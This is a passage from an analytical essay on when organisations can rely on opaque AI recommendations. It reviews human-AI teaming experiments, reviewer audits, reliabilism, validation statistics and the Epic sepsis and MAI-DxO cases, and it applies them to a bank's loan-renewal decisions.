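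*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

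Some explanations do help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that explanations reliably improved people's ability to detect deceptive text, but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations added almost nothing that people couldn't work out by reading the text. This suggests that the bank could test an explanation by checking whether it gives the officer information they don't already have. "Margins have narrowed" adds little for an officer who has just read the accounts, but a note that page 31 contains a guarantee expiring in March might change the decision.

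### Advice in fluent prose

Language models can write explanations that anyone can read, which avoids one problem with heat maps. In Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues' *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 320 people predicted either a student's exam result or a person's income, with help from GPT-4o. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations made people more accurate. People agreed with the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation, and the increase was at least as large when the model was wrong as when it was right. The extremely persuasive explanations were less effective, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

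In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. They chose cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 70% to 75%. People overruled wrong advice 38% of the time with explanations and 40% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose because most of the advice was right. But even the best group made only 67% correct decisions, while accepting every recommendation would have produced 75%.

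Some participants also received one verdict based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the overall advice more often, even though the researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the two conflicted, people's decisions didn't change. A bank that shows its officers one verdict based on the accounts and another based on the correspondence could make them more confident but no better at catching errors.

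Another experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), found no benefit from explanations. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 34% of the time both before and after reading its explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people who read models' standard explanations generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured prose makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no study that tested this directly.

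People also copy a model's words. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that a quarter of the plans people wrote after receiving AI advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 1% of those written without it. People who relied more on the advice also gained more confidence in themselves. Copying may be less common at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with practising doctors, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those who didn't. That is evidence against wholesale copying, though it doesn't show how the doctors would have handled wrong advice.

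References that people can check look more promising. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced overreliance. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can also increase trust when they support the answer only weakly, so page references will help the bank only if its officers open the pages.

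### The oil company's dilemma

People can also rely on AI too little. *AI, you have some explaining to do*, by Thor Schueler of the IT consultancy Avanade, describes a client that had built an AI system to help analysts decide how much to bid for oil and gas exploration leases. The analysts saw little value in the system when it agreed with them and rejected its advice as clearly wrong when it disagreed. Many millions of dollars were at stake and nobody could follow the system's reasoning, so the company never tested the recommendations that contradicted its analysts. As a result, the system could not build a record of being right when they were wrong.

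This is one anecdote about an unnamed client, from a consultant whose firm sells such projects, but researchers have observed much the same thing. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied three radiology departments in an American hospital. The AI tools often contradicted the radiologists without giving reasons, and in only one department did the radiologists consistently use the results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran a trial with 50 physicians. The median diagnostic score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

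The analysts were in a real bind. Suppose an analyst is right in a proportion *a* of cases and the system in a proportion *m*. The analyst switches to the system's answer in a proportion *q* of their disagreements. Suppose too that nothing about a case shows which of them is likelier to be right, because the system gives no reasons and has no record. The switches are then as likely to fall on the system's mistakes as on its successes, and the final accuracy is

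(1 − q)a + qm.

This lies between *a* and *m* whatever the value of *q*, so it never beats the better of the two. An analyst who always rejects contrary advice gets *a*, so the company could have saved the cost of the system, while one who always accepts it gets *m*, so the company could have saved the analyst's time.

Two tasks from Vaccaro and colleagues' review illustrate the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The formula gives 69% if people accept 78% of the contrary advice at random. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. No value of *q* gives 90%, so people must have had some idea of when the AI was wrong, probably because they could see the pictures themselves.

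The formula would not apply to an analyst who deferred only when they felt unsure. But how unsure they should be before deferring depends on the system's accuracy, which the company had never measured.

The analysts were also too quick to dismiss agreement with the system. If an analyst is right 70% of the time and the system 80%, their errors are independent, and there are only two options, then an answer they agree on is right about 90% of the time. That could justify a firmer bid. But the calculation works only if the system's accuracy has been measured, and it fails if the system learned from the analysts' past bids and shares their mistakes.

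### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer's opinion is most useful when the AI's recommendation has not already shaped it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without having seen the AI's answer.

The researchers used more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and predictions of rearrest, to calculate how this procedure would have performed. It beat the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides, on all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average. The main reason was that people who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the independent second person chose the same answer as the AI in 71% of such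 cases.

Under this procedure, the second person had to step in on between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than the usual arrangement, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on a task where people alone did little better than chance. Nobody has yet shown that it works as well in a live trial, where officers might take less care if they know a colleague will settle any disagreement.

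Organisations can also have reviewers write down their own decision before they see the model's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with making people wait for the advice or ask for it. These measures reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

### Time and the authority to refuse

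People check an AI's output less when checking takes longer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time were better at moving away from an AI's wrong suggestion. But time alone isn't enough. Mishra and colleagues made participants spend at least 20 seconds on each car, and the participants still accepted about 60% of the wrong advice.

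Some organisations give reviewers almost no time. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by a computer system over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna disputed the account.

Reviewers also need to be able to reject a recommendation without being penalised. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the algorithm did not determine coverage. Staff with such a target can barely depart from the algorithm's prediction, however much they know about the patient.

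A small obstacle does not always stop people from rejecting a recommendation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied an American child welfare hotline in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff there used a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval.

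### Facts the model lacks

The hotline staff had an advantage over the tool because they knew what the caller had said, while the tool used only administrative records. The bank officer who knows about the second buyer has a similar advantage. Such knowledge lets a reviewer avoid the oil analysts' problem, because it is relevant to some cases and not others.

Experiments suggest that people can use this advantage but don't always do so. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (2022), Hemmer and colleagues asked people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. People who also received a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have, corrected its estimates well enough to beat both the AI and people working alone. Holstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that reminding people of relevant facts a model lacked changed how they used its predictions but didn't necessarily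 improve the results. The bank should therefore ask the officer for the specific fact, as the form described earlier does, instead of telling them that the model doesn't know everything.

### Auditing the reviewers

As with trust, an organisation learns more about the effect of explanations from reviewers' decisions than from their opinions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that doctors' ratings of how useful an AI's explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed its suggestions.

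Suppose the model is right on 95% of renewals and officers overrule it on 0.5%. Even if every overruling was correct, the officers caught only one in ten of the model's mistakes. Agreement is therefore a warning sign when its rate exceeds the model's accuracy, though a high rate is not a fault in itself. Review time can be a warning sign too, because officers who typically confirm a refusal 90 seconds after opening a 40-page file are not reading the file.

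Because real mistakes may be rare, the bank could also plant some by giving officers old files with a recommendation it knows to be wrong. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching simulated baggage images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same holds for loan files, officers will become worse at catching a model's mistakes as the model improves.

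*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a laboratory study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found that participants who had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of this kind. Direct evidence that workplace audits improve review is harder to find. A badly designed audit could also do harm. If the bank only tells officers that they agree too often, they may start overruling good advice to improve their figures.

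### Who takes the blame

Critics argue that human review mainly provides someone to blame. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the person closest to an automated system to the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. When the system fails, that person takes the blame but may have had little control over it. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require, so the policies make faulty systems look safer than they are.

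The evidence supports much of this. An officer who has a few minutes per file, sees the recommendation first and has no information beyond the file will probably catch few errors, yet that officer's name goes on the refusal. Green proposes that a public agency should have to show that its form of review works before relying on it. The bank could test its own review by giving officers a few hundred past renewals with known outcomes, including some with wrong recommendations, and counting how many mistakes they catch. If they catch hardly any, the managers who chose the system and set the officers' workload should answer for the system's wrong refusals.

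## The argument that a good track record is enough

If explanations seldom help people catch a wrong recommendation, an organisation might do better to stop asking how a system reaches its answers and count how often it gets them right. Philosophers call the view behind this proposal reliabilism. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. For opaque AI, the argument goes:

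1. People are justified in relying on medicines whose mechanism nobody knows, and on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow.
2. What justifies them is the record of success behind those medicines and experts.
3. Some opaque AI systems have a record at least as good.
4. So people are justified in relying on those systems too.

Every day, patients take pills and company boards follow their lawyers' advice without inspecting the reasoning behind them, and few people think they are wrong to. But the claim that a record of success justifies this trust is doubtful, because it is roughly true of medicines but much less true of experts.

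### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain after more than half a century of use. The philosopher Alex John London uses both examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that much of medicine has never met the standard of explanation that critics demand of AI. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, and abandoned the operation only after clinical trials showed the theory was false. London therefore calls it "a lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models in every case.

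The three reasons for declining the customer are a little like the surgeons' theory. They sound right, but nobody has counted how often refusals for such reasons turn out to be correct.

London wants regulators to limit each AI system to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and wants trials to compare it with the care patients would otherwise get. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that a good record is enough. A drug's record likewise comes from trials that compare patients who took it with patients who didn't, and it covers a stated condition. Lithium's success with mood disorders, for example, is no reason to take it for a headache. By London's standard, a language model's high marks in professional exams are weak evidence that its credit recommendations are accurate.

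One of London's own examples shows how a good record can mislead. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. These patients had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. London points out that the prediction is correct for patients who receive the usual care, and becomes dangerous only if a hospital uses it to decide who needs that care. Something similar could happen at the bank if officers keep a close watch on companies that depend on a single buyer. Those companies may rarely default as a result, and a model trained on the bank's records may learn that such dependence is safe. Its predictions would look accurate until the bank used them to decide which companies to stop watching.

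London recommends checking which questions a dataset can answer and testing the system on the decision it will support. That is sensible, but the researchers noticed the problem with asthma because they had also trained a readable model on the same data, and it contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The death rates alone would not have alerted them, since those rates matched the prediction. Reading a model can therefore help people find out what its track record measures.

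Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply to the charge of lethal prejudice by pointing out that an accurate system helps patients only if clinicians use it, and that clinicians may prefer one they can interpret. The formula for the oil analysts shows how this could matter. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time. An opaque system is right 90% of the time, but doctors accept its advice in only 30% of disagreements. An interpretable one is right 87% of the time, and they accept its advice in 80%. If they cannot tell when the system is wrong, they will be right 83% of the time with the opaque system and nearly 86% with the interpretable one. These figures are invented, and a hospital could also close the gap by persuading its doctors to accept the opaque system's advice more often. But they show that a less accurate system can lead to more accurate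 decisions.

### A version for computers

Scientists faced the same problem with computer simulations before language models existed. If a simulation has too many steps for anyone to follow, as Humphreys argued, it is unclear why anyone should believe its results. Durán and Formanek (2018) answer in *Grounds for trust* that a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso makes it more likely that tomorrow's will be good if the machine is reliable, but is just luck if the machine is unreliable.

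Standard reliabilism requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anybody knows that it is. This is little use to a bank trying to work out which vendor's system is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that people who call a method reliable must be able to give reasons for saying so, and they describe four sources of such reasons. They were writing about simulations, and some of the sources apply better than others to a language model.

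Verification and validation are the strongest source of evidence that a system is reliable. Verification checks that a program correctly computes the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares the results with the real world. Verification suits a flood simulation, whose equations somebody wrote down in advance. A language model has no equations for credit risk, so verification can show that its arithmetic is correct but not that the arithmetic amounts to a sensible lending policy.

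Robustness analysis, another of the sources, checks whether several different models produce the same result. Durán and Formanek describe a comparison of two epidemic simulations, one of individual Italians and the other of linked populations. If models that differ this much produce the same result, it is probably not a quirk of either. Language models differ less because their developers train them on much of the same text, so their agreement on a fashionable strategy, for instance, is much weaker evidence.

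Expert opinion is also on the list, but it is a weak source because experts can be idiosyncratic. That leaves validation and the history of successful and unsuccessful uses. The case for relying on a language model therefore rests almost entirely on its results, whereas the case for relying on a simulation can also rest on the theory built into it.

A model's track record also depends on which cases are counted, because every recommendation belongs to several categories at once. Suppose the bank's model has been right on 950 of 1,000 renewals. Of these, 900 were routine, and it got 873 right, or 97%. The other 100 were for customers that depended on a single buyer, and it got 77 right. The process behind the recommendation to decline is 95% reliable if it is described as "assessing renewals" and 77% reliable if it is described as "assessing renewals for companies with one large buyer". Reliabilism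 has no rule for choosing between these descriptions, which philosophers call the generality problem. The narrower one is clearly more relevant here, but if the bank keeps narrowing it, to companies with this customer's exact margins and late payments, it will soon have no past cases left. Huang and Grote make the related point that a track record helps to justify using a model across everyone it assesses, while a customer who contests a refusal needs information about that one decision.

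In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators have concentrated too much on explanation and should make validation central. They classify systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. A "valid-opaque" system produces reliable and consistent outputs that nobody can explain, and they think it can be acceptable even in medicine or finance if explaining it would cost too much or make it less accurate. They would treat an explainable but inadequately tested system as only provisional and confine it to experiments and other low-stakes uses. That restriction seems right, and it applies to the toy scoring formula, which anyone can read but which has never predicted a real default.

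But Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel also warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and would require developers to provide explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefits are significant. They leave open how far anyone can assess the validity of systems that keep changing. This is a difficulty for their proposal, because a system that was valid when tested can stop being valid without anybody noticing.

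### What stands behind an expert

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it is often rational to believe experts without being able to check their reasons. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors that reported the lifetime of certain subatomic particles. No single author could have done all the work, and many could not have explained how colleagues arrived at parts of it. If physicists depend on one another like this, a bank officer cannot reasonably insist on following every step of an AI recommendation.

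However, Hardwig's account assumes that the layperson has good reasons to think the expert has good reasons, and that the expert, or someone the expert relies on, has examined the evidence. When a model recommends "decline", there may be nobody who has done that. A reliabilist will reply that a reliable process is enough, whether or not anyone has reasons. That may be correct, but it makes relying on the model more like reading a thermometer than consulting a physicist, which greatly weakens the analogy with experts.

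Another, more practical problem with the analogy is that most people who rely on an expert have never seen the expert's record. Patients rarely know how many of their doctor's diagnoses were right, and few companies know how often their lawyer's advice has held up in court. They rely on other things, and an organisation can ask whether anyone could supply each of these for an AI system.

To get a licence, a doctor must pass exams that cover a small fraction of the cases the doctor will meet. The exams are still informative because people who can answer hard questions about the heart can usually handle easy ones. Language models have a less familiar pattern of strengths and weaknesses, so an exam designed for people is a poorer guide to what they will get wrong. The nearest substitute for a licence is certification for a stated use, which an independent body could grant and withdraw. Ken-Dror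 Feldman and Benoliel recommend certification schemes and outside evaluation of high-risk systems.

Experts also answer for their mistakes. A negligent surveyor can be sued, which encourages care and may compensate the client. A lawsuit cannot deter a model, but it can deter the model's supplier. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel suggest making developers strictly liable for failures, so that they pay for the harm whether or not they were careless. A bank can ask for the same protection in its contract without waiting for the law to change. A supplier that expected errors in 4% of cases, at £50,000 each, would have to charge at least £2,000 a case to cover them all. The quote would give the bank some idea of how confident the supplier is in its product. A refusal to quote would be harder to interpret, since the supplier might refuse because it cannot control what the bank's officers put into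 the file.

A good expert can answer questions and say, "I haven't seen a case like this before". The experiments with hints showed that a language model's answers about its own reasons are unreliable. But the officer can change one fact and rerun the file, and unlike a person, the model won't remember its previous answer. The bank can therefore get much of the benefit of questioning by running these tests itself.

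Finally, an expert who hears about the second buyer will still know about it next year, but a model will have that information only if the bank has recorded it somewhere the system searches.

A reliabilist could accept all this and say that licences and lawsuits matter only because they make experts more reliable, or are signs that they are. If the bank can measure reliability directly, it no longer needs the signs. This is a good reply about licences but a less convincing one about liability, which also provides compensation for the damage when a reliable adviser is wrong. The reply also does not cover broken-leg cases, such as the news about the second buyer.

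### Whether machines face a double standard

People's accounts of their own reasoning can be as unfaithful as a language model's. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none of them mentioned position. A loan officer who cites a customer's margins as the reason for declining a loan may also be wrong about what led to the decision.

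Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that it would be a double standard to demand more detailed explanations from algorithms than from people. When judges and doctors explain their decisions, people accept beliefs and reasons and don't ask what their neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues did not conclude that machines owe no explanation, only that the human standard is lower than many critics of AI assume. Huang and Grote note a similar complaint from critics who think that demands for transparency go well beyond current practice in service industries and public policy.

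In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh defended the double standard, arguing that some situations, such as automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Several differences between an officer and a model support their view. People know roughly how other people go wrong, by getting tired or by favouring their friends, and organisations have built their safeguards around those failings. They have much less experience of a system that changes its verdict because somebody swapped the order of two options. Prejudice in a model also affects every customer the bank has, whereas one prejudiced officer affects the customers of one branch.

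A double standard is usually objectionable because it is unfair to somebody, but a scoring model has no claim to equal treatment. The people with a grievance would be those who received worse decisions because the bank had rejected a better system for lacking an explanation. That is a serious objection when explanations are hard to produce. It hardly applies to demands that are easy to meet, such as rerunning a file without the late payments, and asking this of a machine is not unfair merely because nobody can do it with an officer.

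So the comparison with people refutes the idea that an organisation should never act on reasoning it cannot inspect, but it does not show that a machine deserves the same trust as a person with the same error rate.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system in one hospital

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a study by Microsoft researchers of MAI-DxO, which has about as impressive a record as any opaque adviser. The system uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, ask for information and order tests. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) describes the test, which used 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency admissions. The system and the doctors it was compared with began each case with limited information and had to ask for the rest. A second AI system supplied the answers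 from the original records, and a third compared the final diagnoses with the documented ones.

MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

A hospital has good reason to take this result seriously. Even if only a tenth of the 33-point gap on emergency cases carried over to its own emergency department, about three more patients in every hundred would get the right diagnosis. Refusing the system because nobody can follow its reasoning would mean accepting those extra misdiagnoses, which is the point of London's phrase about prejudice.

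But the gap depends heavily on what the doctors were allowed to use. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without textbooks or online references scored only 22% on the difficult cases, 14 points lower than those who had them. The study also did not include specialist teams, although a generalist in a real hospital would call a specialist about a baffling patient. The simulated cases came with existing records, whereas a doctor on the ward has to decide whether a confused patient's account of last week is accurate. An earlier comparison found a smaller advantage. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians.

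Accuracy scores also count all mistakes equally. The 20% of emergency cases that MAI-DxO got wrong might be mostly harmless confusions between similar infections, or they might include missed heart attacks. The score also measures only how the system performs alone. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians gained little from using a model that did much better without them.

The study, then, justifies a trial in a hospital's own wards, and it may already justify using the system to suggest diagnoses that doctors can confirm. If MAI-DxO suggests a rare disease and a safe, affordable blood test can detect it, the doctor can rely on the test result without knowing how the system arrived at the suggestion. It would be much riskier to send a patient home because the system had ruled a disease out, since nobody would then do the test. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical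 Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent ones, though EconoTimes reports no start date.

The loan case offers no such test, so the bank has to lean harder on the model's record than the hospital does.

### Comparing the costs of being wrong

A track record matters only in comparison with what the organisation would otherwise do. The usual rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost per case, which is the probability of an error multiplied by the average cost of an error. Suppose that, on a portfolio of smaller loans, the bank's model is wrong in 4% of cases at an average cost of £50,000, while the bank's officers are wrong in 6% at an average cost of £30,000. The model makes fewer errors, but the officers are the better choice under this rule because their expected cost is £1,800 a case, compared with £2,000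 for the model.

This can easily happen if the two make different kinds of mistake. Let a wrong renewal cost the bank £120,000 and a wrong refusal £20,000 in lost business:

| Adviser | Wrong renewals | Wrong refusals | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.2% | 2.8% | £2,000 |
| Officers | 0.6% | 5.4% | £1,800 |

The officers are more cautious. They turn away many customers who would have repaid, a mistake that costs the bank little, but they approve only half as many bad loans as the model does.

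The comparison should also include the cost of making the decision. If an officer's time adds £300 a case, the officers cost £2,100 a case and the model is cheaper again. The bank might do better still by combining them. If officers reviewed only the files on which the model recommends renewal, and caught half of its wrong renewals without blocking any good ones, the expected cost of errors would fall to £1,280 a case, before adding the cost of the officers' time. It is doubtful that they would catch half, given how people perform as reviewers, so the bank should measure how many they catch before counting on the saving.

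An average also doesn't show how the losses are spread. Fifty officers make different mistakes, and these are usually scattered over the years. If the model misjudges construction companies, all its bad construction loans may fail in the same recession. A bank that could survive the average loss from either the officers or the model might not survive that one, so it may reasonably give up some income to avoid it, for example by capping how much it lends on the model's advice in any one industry.

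The bank still has to decide whose losses to count when it applies the rule. The £20,000 for a wrong refusal is the bank's own loss, but a sound company that loses its credit line may have to lay off staff or close. If each wrong refusal costs the customer another £30,000, the expected cost per case rises to £2,840 for the model and £3,420 for the officers. The model then becomes the better choice, because the officers are more cautious and wrongly refuse more companies, and customers bear most of the loss from each wrong refusal.

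## What testing, monitoring and proof can establish

The comparison between the model's costs and the officers' costs used exact error rates, but a bank can only estimate these from a sample of cases. Suppose it runs the model on 400 past loan files with known outcomes, and the model gets 12 wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6% to 5.2%. If the true rate were below that range, fewer than one test in 40 would produce 12 or more errors, and the same limit applies to getting 12 or fewer if the true rate were above it.

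That uncertainty can be much larger than the £200 difference in cost per case between the model and the officers. If three of the 12 errors were wrong renewals, which cost £120,000 each, the true rate of wrong renewals could be anything from about 0.2% to 2.2%, and their expected cost anything from £200 to £2,600 a case. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 3% and 4%, the bank would need about 5,300 files each for the model and the officers, or fewer if both judged the same files.

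Rare types of case are harder still. Suppose 20 of the 400 files came from companies that depend on a single buyer, and the model got all 20 right. If its true error rate on such files is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves reasonably possible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a bank checks 20 files and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 files without a mistake, which would take 25 years at 100 renewals a month. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel propose publicly funded datasets for validation, partly to help smaller businesses. For rare cases, pooling files from many banks would probably help more than anything one bank can do.

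A bank can also underestimate its error rate if it uses the same files to choose a prompt and to measure how often that prompt fails. Suppose it tries 20 versions of the prompt, each with a true error rate of 4%. A typical version will get about 16 files wrong, but if the versions make their mistakes independently, the luckiest will get only about nine wrong. The bank would choose that version and believe its error rate was just over 2%. To avoid this, it should choose the prompt on one set of files and measure the error rate on another.

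### A model that met different patients

These calculations hold only if the test files resemble the cases the model will be used on. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example of what can happen when they don't. It scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the software company Epic Systems based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

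*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported AUCs from several hospitals, ranging from 0.47 to 0.83.

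Differences between patients explain only part of this. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, whereas the Michigan team used a clinical definition. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition is imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) add in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so a model can score well by flagging the same patients.

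Epic released a second version in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, and it beat the first version at all four:

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that caught 60% of cases | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
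|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were a fair guide. But a hospital could have learned little from them about how the model would perform on its wards. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but sepsis was much rarer there than in Oregon, so a smaller share of its alarms were correct.

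The results also depend on what the researchers counted. The model calculates a new score for each patient every 15 minutes, and only 2–4% of the individual scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis. On Epic's recommendation, the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught about 42% of the total.

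A vendor's validation of a credit model could mislead a bank in the same ways. The vendor may count a default only after 90 days without payment, while the bank starts to worry after 30, and it may have left out companies with less than three years of accounts. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the sepsis model locally. A bank should do the same with a credit model, using its own definition of an error.

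### Outcomes that nobody observes

A local test needs outcomes, which the bank has only for companies it lent to. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes the same problem in hiring, where employers mostly learn about the performance of the people they hired. All 400 test files must therefore come from customers whose credit lines the bank renewed, and the 3% error rate may not hold for the kind of customer its officers turned away.

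Suppose officers approved 700 out of 1,000 loan applications and refused the other 300. A new model would approve 600 of the 700, and 18 of those 600 borrowers later defaulted. It would also approve 100 of the 300 that the officers refused, and nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. If all 100 had repaid, the default rate among the model's approvals would be 18 in 700, or 2.6%. If all 100 had defaulted, it would be 118 in 700, or 17%.

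The truth is probably nearer the lower figure, but a larger sample of the same kind would have the same gap and so would not show this. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified across the whole range. If not, the bank needs a different kind of evidence. Some refused companies will have borrowed elsewhere, and a credit reference agency may know whether they repaid. For £1,000 overdrafts, the bank could also approve 50 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse, at a cost of at most £50,000, but it could hardly do that with £2 million credit lines.

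### Old files and new models

A customer whose credit line the bank renews today may not default for two or three years. The bank can avoid the wait by testing the model on old files, but a language model may have learned the outcomes in training. If a customer collapsed in 2023 and newspapers reported it, the model may recommend "decline" on the 2022 file because of that news. It won't have that kind of information for today's files. The bank could test only on files from after the model's training data ends, but most of those outcomes aren't known yet.

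The bank can partly get round this by disguising the names, places and dates in old files, though a distinctive set of accounts might still identify a company. It can also compare the model's accuracy on failures that made the news with its accuracy on failures only the bank knew about. If the model does much better on the publicised ones, it has probably memorised them.

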